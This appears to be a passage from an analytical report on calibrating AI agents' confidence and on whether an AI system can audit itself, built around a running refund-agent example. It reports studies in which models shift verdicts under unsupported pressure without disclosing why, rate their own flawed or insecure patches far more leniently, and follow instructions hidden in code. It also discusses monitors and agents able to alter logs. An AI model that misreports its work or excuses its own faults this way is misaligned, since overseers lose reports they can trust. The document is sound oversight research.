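Gemini 3.1 Pro, a large commercial model from Google, answered more of the same questions correctly (71.7% against 65.7%), but its calibration error was twice as high, at 0.248. It was overconfident at every step, by 24 percentage points early in the run and 61 points late, though only 13 observations came from late steps. Its confidence ranked runs better than the step counter, which was no better than chance on runs this short. This result covers only one commercial model and one set of questions, but it shows that a more capable agent can be worse calibrated.

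On the simulated household tasks, which allowed up to 50 steps, two small open-weight models did worse than the step counter on calibration, Brier score and ranking. Counting steps works well there because successful runs finish early. Runs averaged 16 steps on the easiest type of task and 46 on the hardest. An agent still running at step 40 will probably fail, yet the models' confidence in success was far too high late in a run. Their confidence in individual steps was too low at the same time, so an auditor can't use one number to correct the other.

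A company that plans to rely on its agent's confidence should run this comparison on its own tasks, because the result differed between the two kinds of task and the step counter takes almost no effort to run.

### Training an agent against its outcomes

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, tried to improve the stated number itself. At every step the agent writes an action and its confidence $c$ that the run will succeed. When the outcome $Y$ is known, each step earns a reward of $1 - (c - Y)^2$, which is one minus the Brier score of that step. If the true chance of success is $p$, the expected reward is

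$$1 - p(1-p) - (c-p)^2$$

The agent can't change the middle term by changing its confidence, so its reward is highest when it states $c = p$. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to give replies that receive higher rewards. Hathidara added a small reward for writing the confidence in the right format and, in most versions, another that discouraged extreme or uniform answers.

He ran two experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. In the offline experiment, the model trained on recordings of earlier runs and took no actions of its own. The table shows the AUROC of the model's confidence before and after training, and the AUROC of a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the reply.

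| Simulated environment | Before | After | Step number and length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 |
| Text adventure games (TextWorld) | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 |

In two of the three environments, position and length alone predicted success better than the trained confidence did. The confidence still predicted success after Hathidara statistically removed their influence, with AUROCs of 0.626, 0.677 and 0.811. The shopping result rests on only about 20 successes.

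Part of the rise is also due to formatting. The untrained model often failed to write its confidence in the required format, and the software recorded 0.5 whenever it found no readable number. In one shopping test, only 8% of the untrained model's replies contained a readable number. Many identical values pull AUROC towards 0.5. On the steps where the untrained model did give a number, its AUROC was 0.610 on the household tasks and 0.619 on the games, so "near chance" understates what it could already do.

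The online experiment trained the agent on its own live runs of the household tasks. Across four versions of the reward, expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Hathidara attributes much of this to the agent learning how rarely it succeeds. About 20% of runs succeeded, but failed runs were longer, so only about 5% of steps belonged to a successful run. The untrained agent's average confidence was 0.475, and training lowered it to between 0.08 and 0.16. Constantly forecasting the observed success rates would have produced Brier scores of 0.044 to 0.054, the same range as the trained agents' scores.

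The evidence of learning is better in the first three steps of each run, where AUROC rose from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790, compared with 0.708 for an agent trained only to use the right format. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

The agent learned to recognise tasks it would probably fail. Training did not help it tell its good attempts at the same task from its bad ones, and no version met the criterion Hathidara had set for this in advance. Training on the text games did produce such an improvement in the first three steps, but he could not determine whether the confidence reward caused it. With the same limitation, the refund agent might know that delivery questions tend to go badly but not that its reply to a particular customer is going badly.

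Hathidara trained a separate agent for each environment, so the results don't show whether an agent trained in one would be calibrated in another. With a model twice the size, AUROC rose from 0.697 to 0.729, but the confidence interval for the difference included zero. He didn't test any frontier models, and a company that rents a closed model usually can't retrain it this way.

Training can also make other confidence signals misleading. Before the offline training, the spread of the model's token probabilities predicted success better than its stated confidence in all three environments, with an AUROC of 0.667 on the text games and 0.806 on shopping. After training, these AUROCs fell to 0.399 and 0.430. Both are below 0.5, which means the signal tended to assign higher confidence to failures than to successes. An auditor who has validated one of these signals should test it again whenever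 the developer updates the model.

### Checking a claim of calibration

A vendor that says its agent is calibrated should show this on tasks that weren't used to fit the confidence estimates. The data has to be split by task because all the steps of one run share an outcome. If step 4 of a run is in the training set and step 5 is in the test set, the predictor has been trained on the outcome it is tested on. Shared outcomes also affect confidence intervals, so Lin and colleagues resample whole runs, or whole games where an agent played the same game several times, and refit the predictor on every resample. Without refitting, some intervals were about half as wide as they should have been.

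Each confidence level needs enough decisions to estimate its success rate separately. In the earlier example, the refund agent was right in 42 of the 60 decisions it made with 0.9 confidence. The 95% interval for its true success rate runs from 57% to 80%, so the agent is clearly overconfident at that level. It was right in 26 of the 40 decisions it made with 0.6 confidence, but the interval there runs from 50% to 78%. Because that range includes 60%, the data don't establish that the agent is slightly underconfident at that level. Estimating a success rate near 90% to within five points takes about 140 decisions at that level.

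Bins with few decisions also make a well-calibrated agent look miscalibrated. A perfectly calibrated agent, tested on ten decisions in each of ten bins, would typically have an ECE of about 0.1 by chance. Lin and colleagues suggest simulating a perfectly calibrated agent with the same number of decisions in each bin and comparing the real agent's ECE with the simulated agent's.

A valid result can stop holding when the mix of tasks changes. The refund agent's 70% success rate at 0.9 confidence came from 40 requested refunds, 90% of them right, and 20 unrequested ones, 30% of them right. Suppose a shop corrects the 0.9 to 0.70 and the proportions then reverse. The success rate drops to 50%, so the corrected number is 20 points too high, even though the agent behaves exactly as before in each kind of case. This may be what happened to the predictor that moved from exam questions to expert-level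 ones. A fresh sample of labelled decisions would expose the problem and let the shop correct the number again.

Each run also has to be labeled a success or a failure. In Hathidara's experiments the labels come from the simulated environment, and in Lin and colleagues' HotpotQA test they come from a rule that compares the answer with a reference. Zhang and colleagues used a language model as the judge, both to train their predictor and to test it. A predictor trained and tested this way can learn the judge's mistakes and be scored as correct for repeating them. A shop that both trained and tested its refund agent on customer ratings would have the same problem. The auditor should define success before seeing any results and have people check a random sample of the labels against that definition.

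### When the auditor is wrong

An auditor's judgements are also uncertain. The auditor's detection rate is the share of faulty decisions that it flags, and its false-flag rate is the share of sound decisions that it flags.

Suppose an automated auditor with a detection rate of 80% and a false-flag rate of 5% examines 1,000 refunds, of which 20 are faulty. It flags 65 refunds: 16 of the faulty ones and 49 of the 980 sound ones. Only about a quarter of its flags are right, and it misses four faulty refunds. A shop that treated every flag as correct would estimate its fault rate at 6.5%, more than three times the true rate of 2%.

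The shop can recover the true rate if it knows how often the auditor errs. Let $\pi$ be the true fault rate, $s$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-flag rate. The share of decisions flagged is

$$q = \pi s + (1-\pi) f, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

Here that gives $(0.065 - 0.05)/(0.80 - 0.05) = 0.02$. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

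The correction is very sensitive to the assumed false-flag rate. The table keeps the 65 flags fixed and varies only the shop's assumptions about its auditor.

| Assumed detection rate | Assumed false-flag rate | Estimated fault rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 2.0% |
| 60% | 5% | 2.7% |
| 90% | 5% | 1.8% |
| 80% | 3% | 4.5% |
| 80% | 6% | 0.7% |
| 80% | 7% | −0.7% |

A large mistake about the detection rate shifts the estimated fault rate by less than one point, but misjudging the false-flag rate by two points either more than doubles the estimate or makes it negative, which is impossible. Because faults are rare, most flags fall on sound decisions, so a small mistake about how often the auditor flags sound decisions affects the estimate far more than a large one about how often it catches faults.

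Estimating the false-flag rate precisely takes a lot of work. If people confirm that 200 refunds are sound and the auditor flags 10 of them, the estimate is 5%, but the 95% interval runs from 2.7% to 9.0%. The estimated fault rate could then be anywhere from zero to almost 5%. Even if both error rates were known exactly, chance variation in the number of flags would leave a range from about zero to 4%.

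The corrected rate also applies only to the group as a whole, so the shop can't use it to decide which refunds to reverse. For that, people have to check the 65 flagged cases, which include 16 real faults. The other four faults are among the 935 refunds that the auditor passed, and a random check of 100 of those would more likely than not find none.

Benchmark figures can make the flags look far more reliable. If half of the 1,000 refunds were faulty, the same auditor would flag 425, and 94% of its flags would be right. Benchmarks often contain about as many faulty cases as sound ones because this makes detection easier to measure. Vendors of auditing tools should therefore report detection and false-flag rates separately, so that buyers can calculate what share of flags would be right at their own fault rate.

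### Auditing agents checked against the trace

The false-flag rate is also the hardest number to find in published work on auditing agents. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, built simulated workplaces in which several agents share a job and can together break a rule that none of them breaks alone. In one, service agents each give a customer a credit within their own limit, but the total exceeds the company's cap of $40. An auditing agent reads the record of a run and the company's policies. It reports where the problem arose and what harm resulted, and must cite the steps that support each claim.

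The researchers gave the auditor 100 runs, 44 of which contained the fault they were studying. They tried four models as the auditor, and also tested one of them with a plain request to audit the run, without the required report format.

| Auditor's model | Runs with the fault that it flagged | Other runs with a finding | Findings with traceable citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44 of 44 | 33 of 56 | 80 of 81 |
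| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 44 of 44 | 28 of 56 | 83 of 85 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 of 44 | 22 of 56 | 70 of 73 |
| Grok 4.20 Reasoning | 18 of 44 | 10 of 56 | 21 of 28 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, plain request | 43 of 44 | 42 of 56 | 42 of 87 |

Three of the models missed few or none of the faults. A model that found all 44 probably has a true detection rate above 90% on runs like these. Faults in a working company may be less clear-cut than simulated ones, however. The report format hardly affected detection but made the findings much easier to check.

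A traceable citation points to a real step and quotes it correctly, but that step may not support the finding. Ma and colleagues assess separately whether it does.

The researchers do not count the findings on the other 56 runs as false flags, because a run without the fault under study can contain a different one. This is reasonable, but it leaves the false-flag rate unknown. They examined four of these findings closely and judged that all four described real problems, such as a customer being told about a concession that nobody had recorded, but they had chosen these four because the evidence was easy to follow. In a later audit of 100 new runs, made after the researchers had repaired the workplaces, the auditing agent reported 30 further problems, which the researchers classified as 14 related risks, 14 operational failures and 2 unproven leads. If that proportion held for the 33 runs,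 few of the flags would be false, but the researchers who made these judgements had also built the tool.

In the worst case, if all 33 were false flags, the rate would be 59%, and the auditing agent would flag about 600 of the shop's 1,000 refunds to find 20 faulty ones. Before a shop could use such a tool to estimate its fault rate, people who had not helped build it would have to read a random sample of its findings. They could not rely on the tool's own confidence, which was 0.97 or 0.98 for each of the four findings the researchers examined.

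The auditing agent also read 100 runs from an outside collection and filed 29 findings, all with traceable citations. The researchers withheld the collection's own labels from the agent and don't report how well its findings match those labels. The test shows that the report format works on unfamiliar records, but it doesn't measure the agent's detection rate or false-flag rate on them.

### Results that come from the auditor's software

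The software around an auditor can change its findings without leaving any sign in the reported numbers. Suppose a language model reviews the 1,000 refunds and the software can't read 100 of its replies, with unreadable replies equally common for sound and faulty refunds. If the software records these refunds as sound, the number of flags falls from 65 to about 58, and the corrected fault rate from 2% to about 1.1%. If it records them as faulty, the corrected rate rises to more than 14%. This choice may be a single line of code, and a report that gives only the final rate would not reveal it. The same problem occurred in Hathidara's data, where unreadable numbers became 0.5.

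Dropping difficult cases can also bias the results. In one of Lin and colleagues' household experiments, their software abandoned all 32 runs in progress whenever a planning program took longer than two minutes, and they lost 96 of 512 runs this way. They disclose this and note that it may have removed states that were hard for the planner. A reader who saw only the remaining 416 runs would have no reason to suspect that any had been dropped.

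Information from the future can also leak into the features. When Lin and colleagues gave their step counter the final length of each HotpotQA run, its AUROC rose from 0.562 to 0.645. They included this version as a warning, but an auditor who computed features from finished logs could easily make the same mistake without noticing.

The statistical procedure and the software version can also determine the conclusion. On HotpotQA, the step counter appeared significantly better calibrated than the agent, but when the researchers refitted the predictors on every resample, the interval for the difference included zero. In Ma and colleagues' study, one version of the checking software gave a report zero on every count, while a later version accepted the report's structure and rejected only its citations.

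An auditor can guard against much of this by fixing the rules for unreadable replies, exclusions and scoring before the audit starts, and publishing how many cases each rule affected. The auditor should also repeat the analysis under other reasonable rules. If the shop's fault rate is 1% under one rule and 14% under another, the auditor should report both and withhold a verdict until someone has read the 100 unreadable replies.

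## The argument that a system cannot independently audit itself

Detection and false-flag rates can describe any auditor, including an agent that reviews its own refunds. Many people would reject that agent's report whatever its error rates, because they think nobody can audit themselves. Accountants have put their version of this principle in writing, so we start with their rules.

### Independence in accounting

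IESBA (2025), the board that writes the international ethics code for accountants, splits independence into two parts. Independence of mind means that the auditor reaches a conclusion without influences that compromise professional judgement. Independence in appearance means avoiding circumstances that would probably lead a reasonable and informed outsider to conclude that the auditor's integrity, objectivity or scepticism had suffered. Someone who audits her brother's company fairly has independence of mind but not independence in appearance.

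The code lists five threats to independence. The last column below applies them to a refund agent that audits itself, a case the code does not discuss.

| Threat | What might go wrong | Counterpart for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | A financial or other interest sways the accountant | The agent's developer sells more if the report is clean |
| Self-review | The accountant fails to evaluate earlier work properly | The model that chose the refund judges whether it was reasonable |
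| Advocacy | The accountant promotes the client's position too far | The agent's instructions tell it to keep customers happy |
| Familiarity | A long or close relationship makes the accountant too accepting | The agent's memory is full of its own well-rated refunds |
| Intimidation | Pressure deters the accountant from acting objectively | The developer can retrain a model whose reports it dislikes |

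The closest match is the self-review threat, which arises when an accountant has to rely on an earlier judgement, whether their own or a colleague's. Handing the file to someone else in the same firm therefore doesn't remove the threat.

Under the code, none of the five threats makes an audit impossible. The accountant asks whether a reasonable outsider would find the threat acceptable and, if not, removes its cause, applies safeguards or turns down the work. The claim that a system *cannot* independently audit itself is stronger. At least four arguments support it, but they don't all prove the same thing.

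### One party cannot be two

The shortest argument is about the meaning of the word:

1. An audit is a judgement of one party by another.
2. In a self-audit, the judge and the judged are the same party.
3. So a self-audit is not an audit.

Sawaf (2026), in *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance*, gives a philosophical version of the argument. He argues that governance is the exercise of authority, oversight and accountability over something else, so a system that governs itself isn't governed at all. He considers the objection that a self-driving car still drives. He replies that the car drives because it moves its passengers no matter who steers, but a football team that officiates its own match has no referee, and drivers who issue their own licences have no licences. He groups auditing with refereeing and licensing.

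One possible objection to the first premise is that many companies have internal audit departments and call their work auditing. Sawaf answers that institutions that claim to govern themselves in fact spread authority across separate roles and operate under outside oversight. That seems right for internal auditors, who don't usually audit their own work.

The second premise depends on what counts as a single party. Sawaf considers a monitoring program run by the company that built the agent to be self-governance, because the same organisation controls both and profits from one of them. Someone else might count the monitor as a second party because it has its own code and instructions. The definition of an audit can't settle this, because it requires two parties but doesn't say what makes them separate.

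Even if both premises hold, the conclusion is only about what to call the system's report on itself. The refund agent might reread its log and correctly report that it paid £38 nobody had asked for, and the shop could confirm this in a minute. Sawaf accepts that such a report can be accurate. He argues that even an internal mechanism that caught every harmful response would not be governance, because nobody outside could verify its account of what it did. His objection is about legitimacy, which may matter little to a reader who only wants to know whether the refund was a mistake.

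### Who gains from a clean report

A second argument gives a reason to expect inaccuracy:

1. The audited party gains from a clean report.
2. A party that gains from a report leans towards it, even while trying to be fair.
3. So a clean self-audit deserves little trust.

There is good evidence for the second premise when applied to people, and Sawaf's historical examples add to it. Banks once had more say over whether they held enough capital, and he argues that the failures that followed led to independent supervision. But the first premise is doubtful for a model. The refund agent has no salary or shares and keeps none of the money it saves or spends. Its developer has an obvious interest in a clean report, and the shop may have one too.

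The developer's interest can affect the verdict even if the model has none, because the developer trains the model, writes the instructions for the self-audit, and chooses which reports to publish. If training rewards a model for passing its own checks, the model will learn to pass them, which is much the same in practice as having an interest in the verdict.

*Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (Wang, October 2026) tests how far models follow other people's interests. Models played a senior associate auditing a fictional manufacturer, and each estimated an allowance or reserve that, by the audit team's reckoning, management had set too low. One of four people then told the model that its estimate was too high or too low, without giving a reason or new evidence: the partner in charge, a colleague of equal rank, a reviewer from another firm or the client's chief financial officer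 (CFO). The experiment covered twelve settings, each pairing a model with a level of reasoning, and produced 9,050 responses to these messages.

The partner's unsupported opinion significantly changed the average estimate in nine of the twelve settings, and the colleague's and the outside reviewer's each did so in seven. The client's CFO had much less effect. A lower estimate suited him, but when he said the estimate was too high, the GPT-6 settings, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never lowered it. Claude Haiku 5.5 lowered it in about a third of trials, and the two Qwen settings did so in about a quarter.

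In some trials the partner also hinted at a promotion for the model, or the CFO hinted at a job with the client. Compared with an irrelevant remark of similar length, a hint reduced the models' movement towards the challenger's view by 5.8% of the gap between management's figure and the audit team's. The share of responses that referred the matter upwards rose by 41 percentage points, and the share that named a threat to independence rose by 59. Almost all the commercial models' explanations described the CFO's job offer as a threat, but none of Opus's described the promotion as one.

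These results count against the idea that a model will side with whoever offers it something, but less strongly than they appear to. A language model can't take a job as a controller, so its resistance to the hint of one is little evidence of how it would respond to something its training has rewarded. Both hints also praised the model's work, and an early version of the irrelevant remark that contained praise reduced yielding on its own. For the GPT-6 models, Opus and Sonnet, Wang could not separate the hint's effect on the estimates from the effect of praise. The models were judging a client's accounts rather than their own decisions, and no human auditors took the same test.

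The experiment does expose a weakness unrelated to gain. Most of the models changed their answers when people with no stake in the result objected, and they usually worked out the new figure from the case materials without mentioning the person who had objected. Suppose a manager at the shop reviews the agent's self-audit and says she thinks the refund was fine. The agent may then revise its verdict and justify it without mentioning her. To someone reading the file, the agent would appear to have reached the same conclusion as the manager independently.

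*Who Audits the Auditors?* found a similar effect between two models. In 150 borderline cases, one model made a decision that the evidence didn't quite support, and another audited it. The auditor usually noticed the gap. After the first model explained itself, without new evidence, the auditor changed its verdict to compliant in 12% of cases, often with caveats. Reminding the auditor to stay independent cut this to 4%. None of the 25 cases without an explanation ended in wrongful approval, but that is a small sample. A true rate of 11% would produce no wrongful approvals in 25 cases about one time in twenty.

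If the effect is real, it is a particular problem for self-audits. An outside auditor can form a view of a decision before reading the agent's explanation, but an agent that audits itself by rereading its trajectory reads the explanation first. For example, its thought that a refund should satisfy the customer appears just before the payment.

### When the fault also does the checking

The third argument doesn't need anyone to gain anything:

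1. The system that made the decision also judges it.
2. Whatever caused a faulty decision also distorts the judgement.
3. So the system will tend to miss its own faults.

Sawaf argues that if a system drifts, its evaluation of itself drifts too, and that anyone who compromises the system also compromises the evaluation. He allows exceptions where the evaluator is trivially separate, like a thermostat measuring a room, or where its failures are independent of the system's. He thinks neither exception can apply to an AI system judging its own behaviour, and that better engineering won't change this.

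The second premise is true of only some faults. Suppose the refund agent makes 100 faulty refunds, 60 because its memory led it to believe that refunds earn high scores and 40 because it misread an order number. The agent then reviews all 100 with the same memory in place. It will probably catch most of the misread numbers, since it may read them correctly the second time. But it will approve most of the others for the same reason it made them. If it catches 36 of the 40 misreadings and 6 of the other 60 faults, it finds 42 in total. The review is still useful, but the faults it misses are the ones the shop most needs to know about, because they will keep happening.

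The shop could also be badly misled about how many faults there are. Suppose it tests the self-audit by planting misread order numbers, and finds a detection rate of 90%. Correcting the 42 findings by that rate gives an estimate of about 47 faults, less than half the true number. The shop can't discover this mistake from the self-audit, because the findings don't include the faults it missed. The argument seems soundest on this point. A system can find many of its own faults, but it can't tell how many it shares with its checker, so someone else has to label a sample of the decisions.

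The source of the fault also matters. If the memory notes caused the refund, the same model could review the decision without them. The agents that Shao and colleagues tested behaved safely when they had no memory of past actions, so removing that memory might well restore their judgement too. If training caused the fault, removing the notes won't help. Knowing that the auditor and the agent are "the same system" is therefore not enough to predict which errors they will share. Researchers have measured these shared errors directly by having models judge their own work.

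Wang's control condition included a simple kind of self-review, in which a follow-up message thanked the model and asked it to confirm or revise its own estimate. In ten of the twelve settings, the estimate barely moved. Because the cases have no correct answer, the experiment can't show whether the first estimates were sensible or the second look merely repeated them. A shop that reads "I have checked this refund and it is fine" has the same difficulty.

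### Gödel's theorem

Blog posts about AI evaluation sometimes support this argument with Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems. Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system that can express basic arithmetic and has rules a machine could check contains true statements that it can't prove. His second theorem adds that such a system can't prove its own consistency. Neither theorem by itself shows that no AI system can verify itself.

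Gödel's second incompleteness theorem doesn't establish that a system cannot independently audit itself. The theorem concerns consistent systems that derive statements from axioms. A language model has no axioms, and its answers contradict each other fairly often. An audit also involves checking facts, such as whether a customer requested a refund, rather than proving consistency. Anyone who reads the customer's message can check that, including the agent.

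Gödel's second incompleteness theorem would also apply to outside auditors. A stronger formal system can prove that a weaker one is consistent, but it can't prove its own consistency, so the same doubt applies to the stronger system. If this limit disqualified an agent from auditing itself, it would disqualify every other auditor too.

A simpler argument does not depend on a theorem. An inconsistent formal system can prove anything, including its own consistency, so a system's proof of its own consistency would not show that it is consistent. Likewise, an unreliable agent can write that it is reliable, just as a reliable one can.

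### Who writes the evidence

The last argument moves from the judge to the record:

1. An audit is only as good as the evidence behind it.
2. The audited system produces that evidence.
3. So a self-audit adds nothing to the system's own word.

Accounting Today's *AI cannot audit itself, and the profession knows why* names three conditions for a trustworthy audit: the auditor must be independent of the entity, have unrestricted access to the underlying records, and apply a standard set by someone outside the entity. The article compares an AI system's statements about its own reliability to a management representation, the accounting term for a company's assurance about itself. Auditors collect these assurances, but the auditing standards that Wang reviews don't accept them as sufficient evidence. Documents prepared under a company's own controls don't corroborate management's claim that those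 controls work.

The second premise is only partly true of an agent. The refund agent wrote the thought in its trajectory and may have written the memory note, but the customer wrote the question about the parcel. Separate software ran the payment call, and the payment company has its own record of the £38. A self-audit that compares the agent's account with that record uses evidence the agent didn't write. The argument does apply to the agent's stated reasons, and it would apply to everything if the agent could alter its logs, as some agents can.

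An outside firm that receives only the agent's own account of what it did is no better able to audit the agent than the agent itself. The argument therefore supports a rule that every auditor must have evidence beyond that account.

Accounting Today goes further and claims that current AI development fails all three conditions without exception, with no external auditor anywhere. This is too strong, because METR and the British government's AI Security Institute both evaluate leading companies' models from outside, although their access is limited and their work is not a financial-style audit. The article also says that chatbots confirmed its case, and quotes one as saying "you cannot fully verify that I am reliable". By the article's own standard, this is another management representation, because a model's statement about itself is not independent evidence even when it is critical.

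### What a self-audit can still contribute

Defenders of self-audits can reply that the company that built a model can read its activations and training data, while an outside auditor usually can't. Sawaf grants this and says that serious oversight has to reach the reasoning inside the system. He proposes a separate layer, answerable to someone other than the operator, that inspects everything passing between the system and its users and can stop it. This layer would be independent and might be very useful, but it would have access only to inputs and outputs, not to the internal reasoning that he says oversight has to reach. He leaves the technical design to a later paper.

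The reply that insiders have better access is also weaker for the model than for its developer. An agent may have some privileged access to itself, but the experiments with hinted multiple-choice questions give little reason to assume that its reports draw on that access.

Cost is a better reason. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports figures from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, on how it monitors its internal agents. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on its most-used internal platform. That month, an automated monitor examined more than a billion of their decisions before the actions took effect and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in total. Another system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people receive about 50 of them.

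No outside firm could read a billion decisions a month with human staff, so a company that waited for an independent auditor would leave nearly all of them unexamined. But the number of actions a monitor blocks doesn't show how many bad actions it missed. To estimate that, someone would have to examine a sample of the decisions it allowed.

Finally, evidence from an interested or related source is still evidence. Suppose that in the earlier example of the shop where 2% of refunds are faulty, the agent's self-audit detects half of the faulty refunds and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. A flag then raises the chance that a refund is faulty from 2% to 17%, while a pass lowers it only to 1.1%. The faults an agent reports in its own work are therefore well worth following up, even though a clean report changes very little.

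A second self-audit may not help. If the agent makes the same mistakes again, another clean report leaves the chance of a fault at 1.1%. A clean report from a different auditor, with the same error rates but unrelated mistakes, would lower it to about 0.6%. This benefit of independence is fairly modest for a single refund, but it would be much larger for faults that the agent nearly always misses.

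These calculations need the self-audit's error rates, which the shop can't get from the self-audit itself. Without them, the shop can't tell how strong the self-audit's evidence is, so the reply works best when somebody else has already tested the agent's judgement on labelled cases like these.

### Whether human auditors are independent

Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein (1997) argued in *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* that outside auditors aren't independent either. They were writing after a series of American accounting scandals. In one, auditors missed manipulations that had overstated the earnings of Phar-Mor, a chain of discount drugstores, by $985 million. The usual explanations were negligence and corruption, but Bazerman and his colleagues thought honest auditors would fail in the same way, because companies hire, pay and dismiss the firms that audit them.

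The argument is based on psychological experiments, which suggest that self-interest distorts people's judgement without their noticing. The auditing profession's rules instead assume that an auditor first forms a fair judgement and is then tempted to misreport it. Moral appeals and punishments should work if that assumption is right.

In the experiments, participants read the same documents about a collision between a car and a motorcycle, took the role of plaintiff or defendant, and predicted what a neutral judge would award. Plaintiffs predicted much higher awards than defendants. Paying participants for accurate predictions didn't measurably reduce the gap, and neither did having them write an essay for the other side. Participants who learned about the bias expected it in their opponents but not in themselves. When participants learned their roles only after reading the documents, the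 bias shrank substantially and almost every pair settled quickly.

In a later study, Bazerman and colleagues gave 139 auditors five ambiguous cases, according to Accounting Today's *Paper's findings not new to profession*. Half of the auditors imagined that the company under audit had hired them, and the other half imagined that a business partner of the company had. Those who imagined working for the company were 30% more likely to find that its accounts followed the rules, even though nobody paid them for that answer.

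The 1997 argument seems to prove too much if it shows that no paid auditor can be independent. Every auditor works for someone, so an agent's self-audit would be no worse than anyone else's audit, and the objection to self-audits would fail.

The paper makes a narrower claim than its title suggests: impartiality is impossible only "under current institutional arrangements", and it discusses ways to change them. A government body could appoint the auditors or set their fees, companies could be required to change auditors from time to time, and audit firms could be barred from selling their clients other services. *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, by Bazerman and Loewenstein, advises the American securities regulator to remove the conflicts of interest instead of pursuing better training or stronger sanctions.

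The evidence behind the 1997 argument also shows that bias comes in degrees. It depended on when people learned their roles, and the auditors in the later study shifted their verdicts without approving everything. An arrangement can therefore be more or less independent. The same assumption underlies IESBA's code, which requires auditors to assess whether a threat is acceptable. Read this way, the 1997 argument is a reason to check the outside auditor's arrangements as well, but it doesn't make self-audits and outside audits equivalent. A field experiment with environmental auditors in Gujarat, India, suggests that who appoints and pays the auditor matters in practice.

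In the lawsuit experiments, people were biased by the role they had been given, even when they were paid to be accurate. Having no money at stake may therefore not protect models from bias, since they take on roles readily. An agent instructed to keep customers happy might judge its own refunds from that role, even with nothing to gain. Nobody has shown that this happens, but Wang's experiment doesn't rule it out, because every model in it played an auditor. A direct test would have the same model judge the same refund twice, once with the agent's instructions and once with an auditor's.

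### A company's model rates the company's research

Anthropic published a figure in September 2026 that raises all of these issues. It said Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic says its own models made the ratings behind this figure.

According to Mint, Anthropic compiled the index by examining internal work records, including Slack messages, and rating the work on a scale from AL0, where AI has no part, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at a level where AI collaborates or leads, and none was at AL5.

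The scale came from Epoch AI, an outside research organisation, not from the company. But "large portions" and "most" are close in meaning, and much of the work lies near the boundary between them. If 90% of the work was at AL3 or AL4, and the models rated one in five AL3 tasks as AL4 but made no other mistakes, a reported AL4 share of 26% would mean a true share of only 10%.

The rise since February is harder to explain this way. At the same error rate, February's reported share of below 1% would mean that less than 5% of the work was at AL3. If collaboration was already common in February, the error rate must have been lower then. It may have risen later, for instance if Anthropic changed the rating model or if staff began to describe their work differently. A breakdown of the February figure would help to settle this.

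An interested party could be biased in either direction. A high figure would advertise what Claude can do, while a low one would reassure people who worry about AI systems building their successors. Claude has no obvious stake in either, but it could still misjudge how much of a task it led. Some records may also contain Claude's own accounts of its work, in which case it would be relying on evidence it helped to write.

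The figure supports the claim that, by Anthropic's own measurement, the share of work led by Claude rose steeply in six months. It doesn't support treating 26% as exact, or comparing it with a figure from another company that used a different rater. It also doesn't measure whether the work was good or whether research went faster.

Using human raters would not remove the problem. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Part of the evidence was a survey about use of the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and noted that earlier research had found it hard to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

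Discarding company figures would leave very little evidence. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes public evidence on the automation of AI research as almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. A self-rated index is better than publishing nothing, especially if the company repeats it with the same method.

Anthropic could make the audit considerably stronger with little effort by having outside researchers rate a random sample of the same records without seeing the models' ratings. The researchers could then publish how often the two sets of ratings agreed at AL3 and at AL4. This would expose most rating errors, but it would not reveal work missing from the records or show whether Claude described its own work accurately.

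## Whether a fresh copy or a different model is independent

A shop that doesn't want its refund agent to audit itself could give the audit to a fresh copy of the same model, another version, another vendor's model, a fixed rule or a person. Each of these removes some of the reasons the agent and its auditor might miss the same fault, but leaves others.

### The same conversation or a fresh one

The simplest self-audit adds a question to the end of the conversation, such as "How risky was that action?" It needs almost no extra software, and it is cheap because the model can reuse its computation on the earlier text. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested how this arrangement affects the verdict. They used ten models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, and compared ratings of the same action in three positions:

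- Same turn: the model produces the action and rates it in one reply.
- Previous turn: the action appears as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asks for a rating.
- Fresh context: a new conversation begins with a user message that presents the action without saying who produced it.

In one test, the models wrote code patches for real software bugs, and the software's own tests showed which patches worked. In a fresh context, the models' ratings separated working patches from failing ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. This fell to 0.89 when the patch was in the same turn as the rating and 0.92 when it was in the previous turn. Ratings rose more for failing patches than for working ones, so the bias was largest for the patches a review most needs to catch. These AUROCs appear to come from one pairing of models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and may not be typical of all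 ten models. Every model showed the bias in some tests, but not in every test.

In another test, instructions that the researchers hid in the program code led models to write insecure patches. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when it was presented as the model's own work. Some ratings reversed completely, with Claude Opus 4 sometimes rating the risk of a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context but 0 in its own conversation. Reversals in the other direction were 5 to 10 times rarer. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 think longer before rating did not consistently help.

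The bias was strongest when a model rated an action it had produced itself, and often weak or absent when the researchers pasted another model's work into its earlier turn. In the patch test, AUROC was 0.99 with pasted work, even when that work appeared in the previous turn. A developer who tests a self-review on a fixed set of examples would therefore overestimate how well it will perform on the agent's own decisions.

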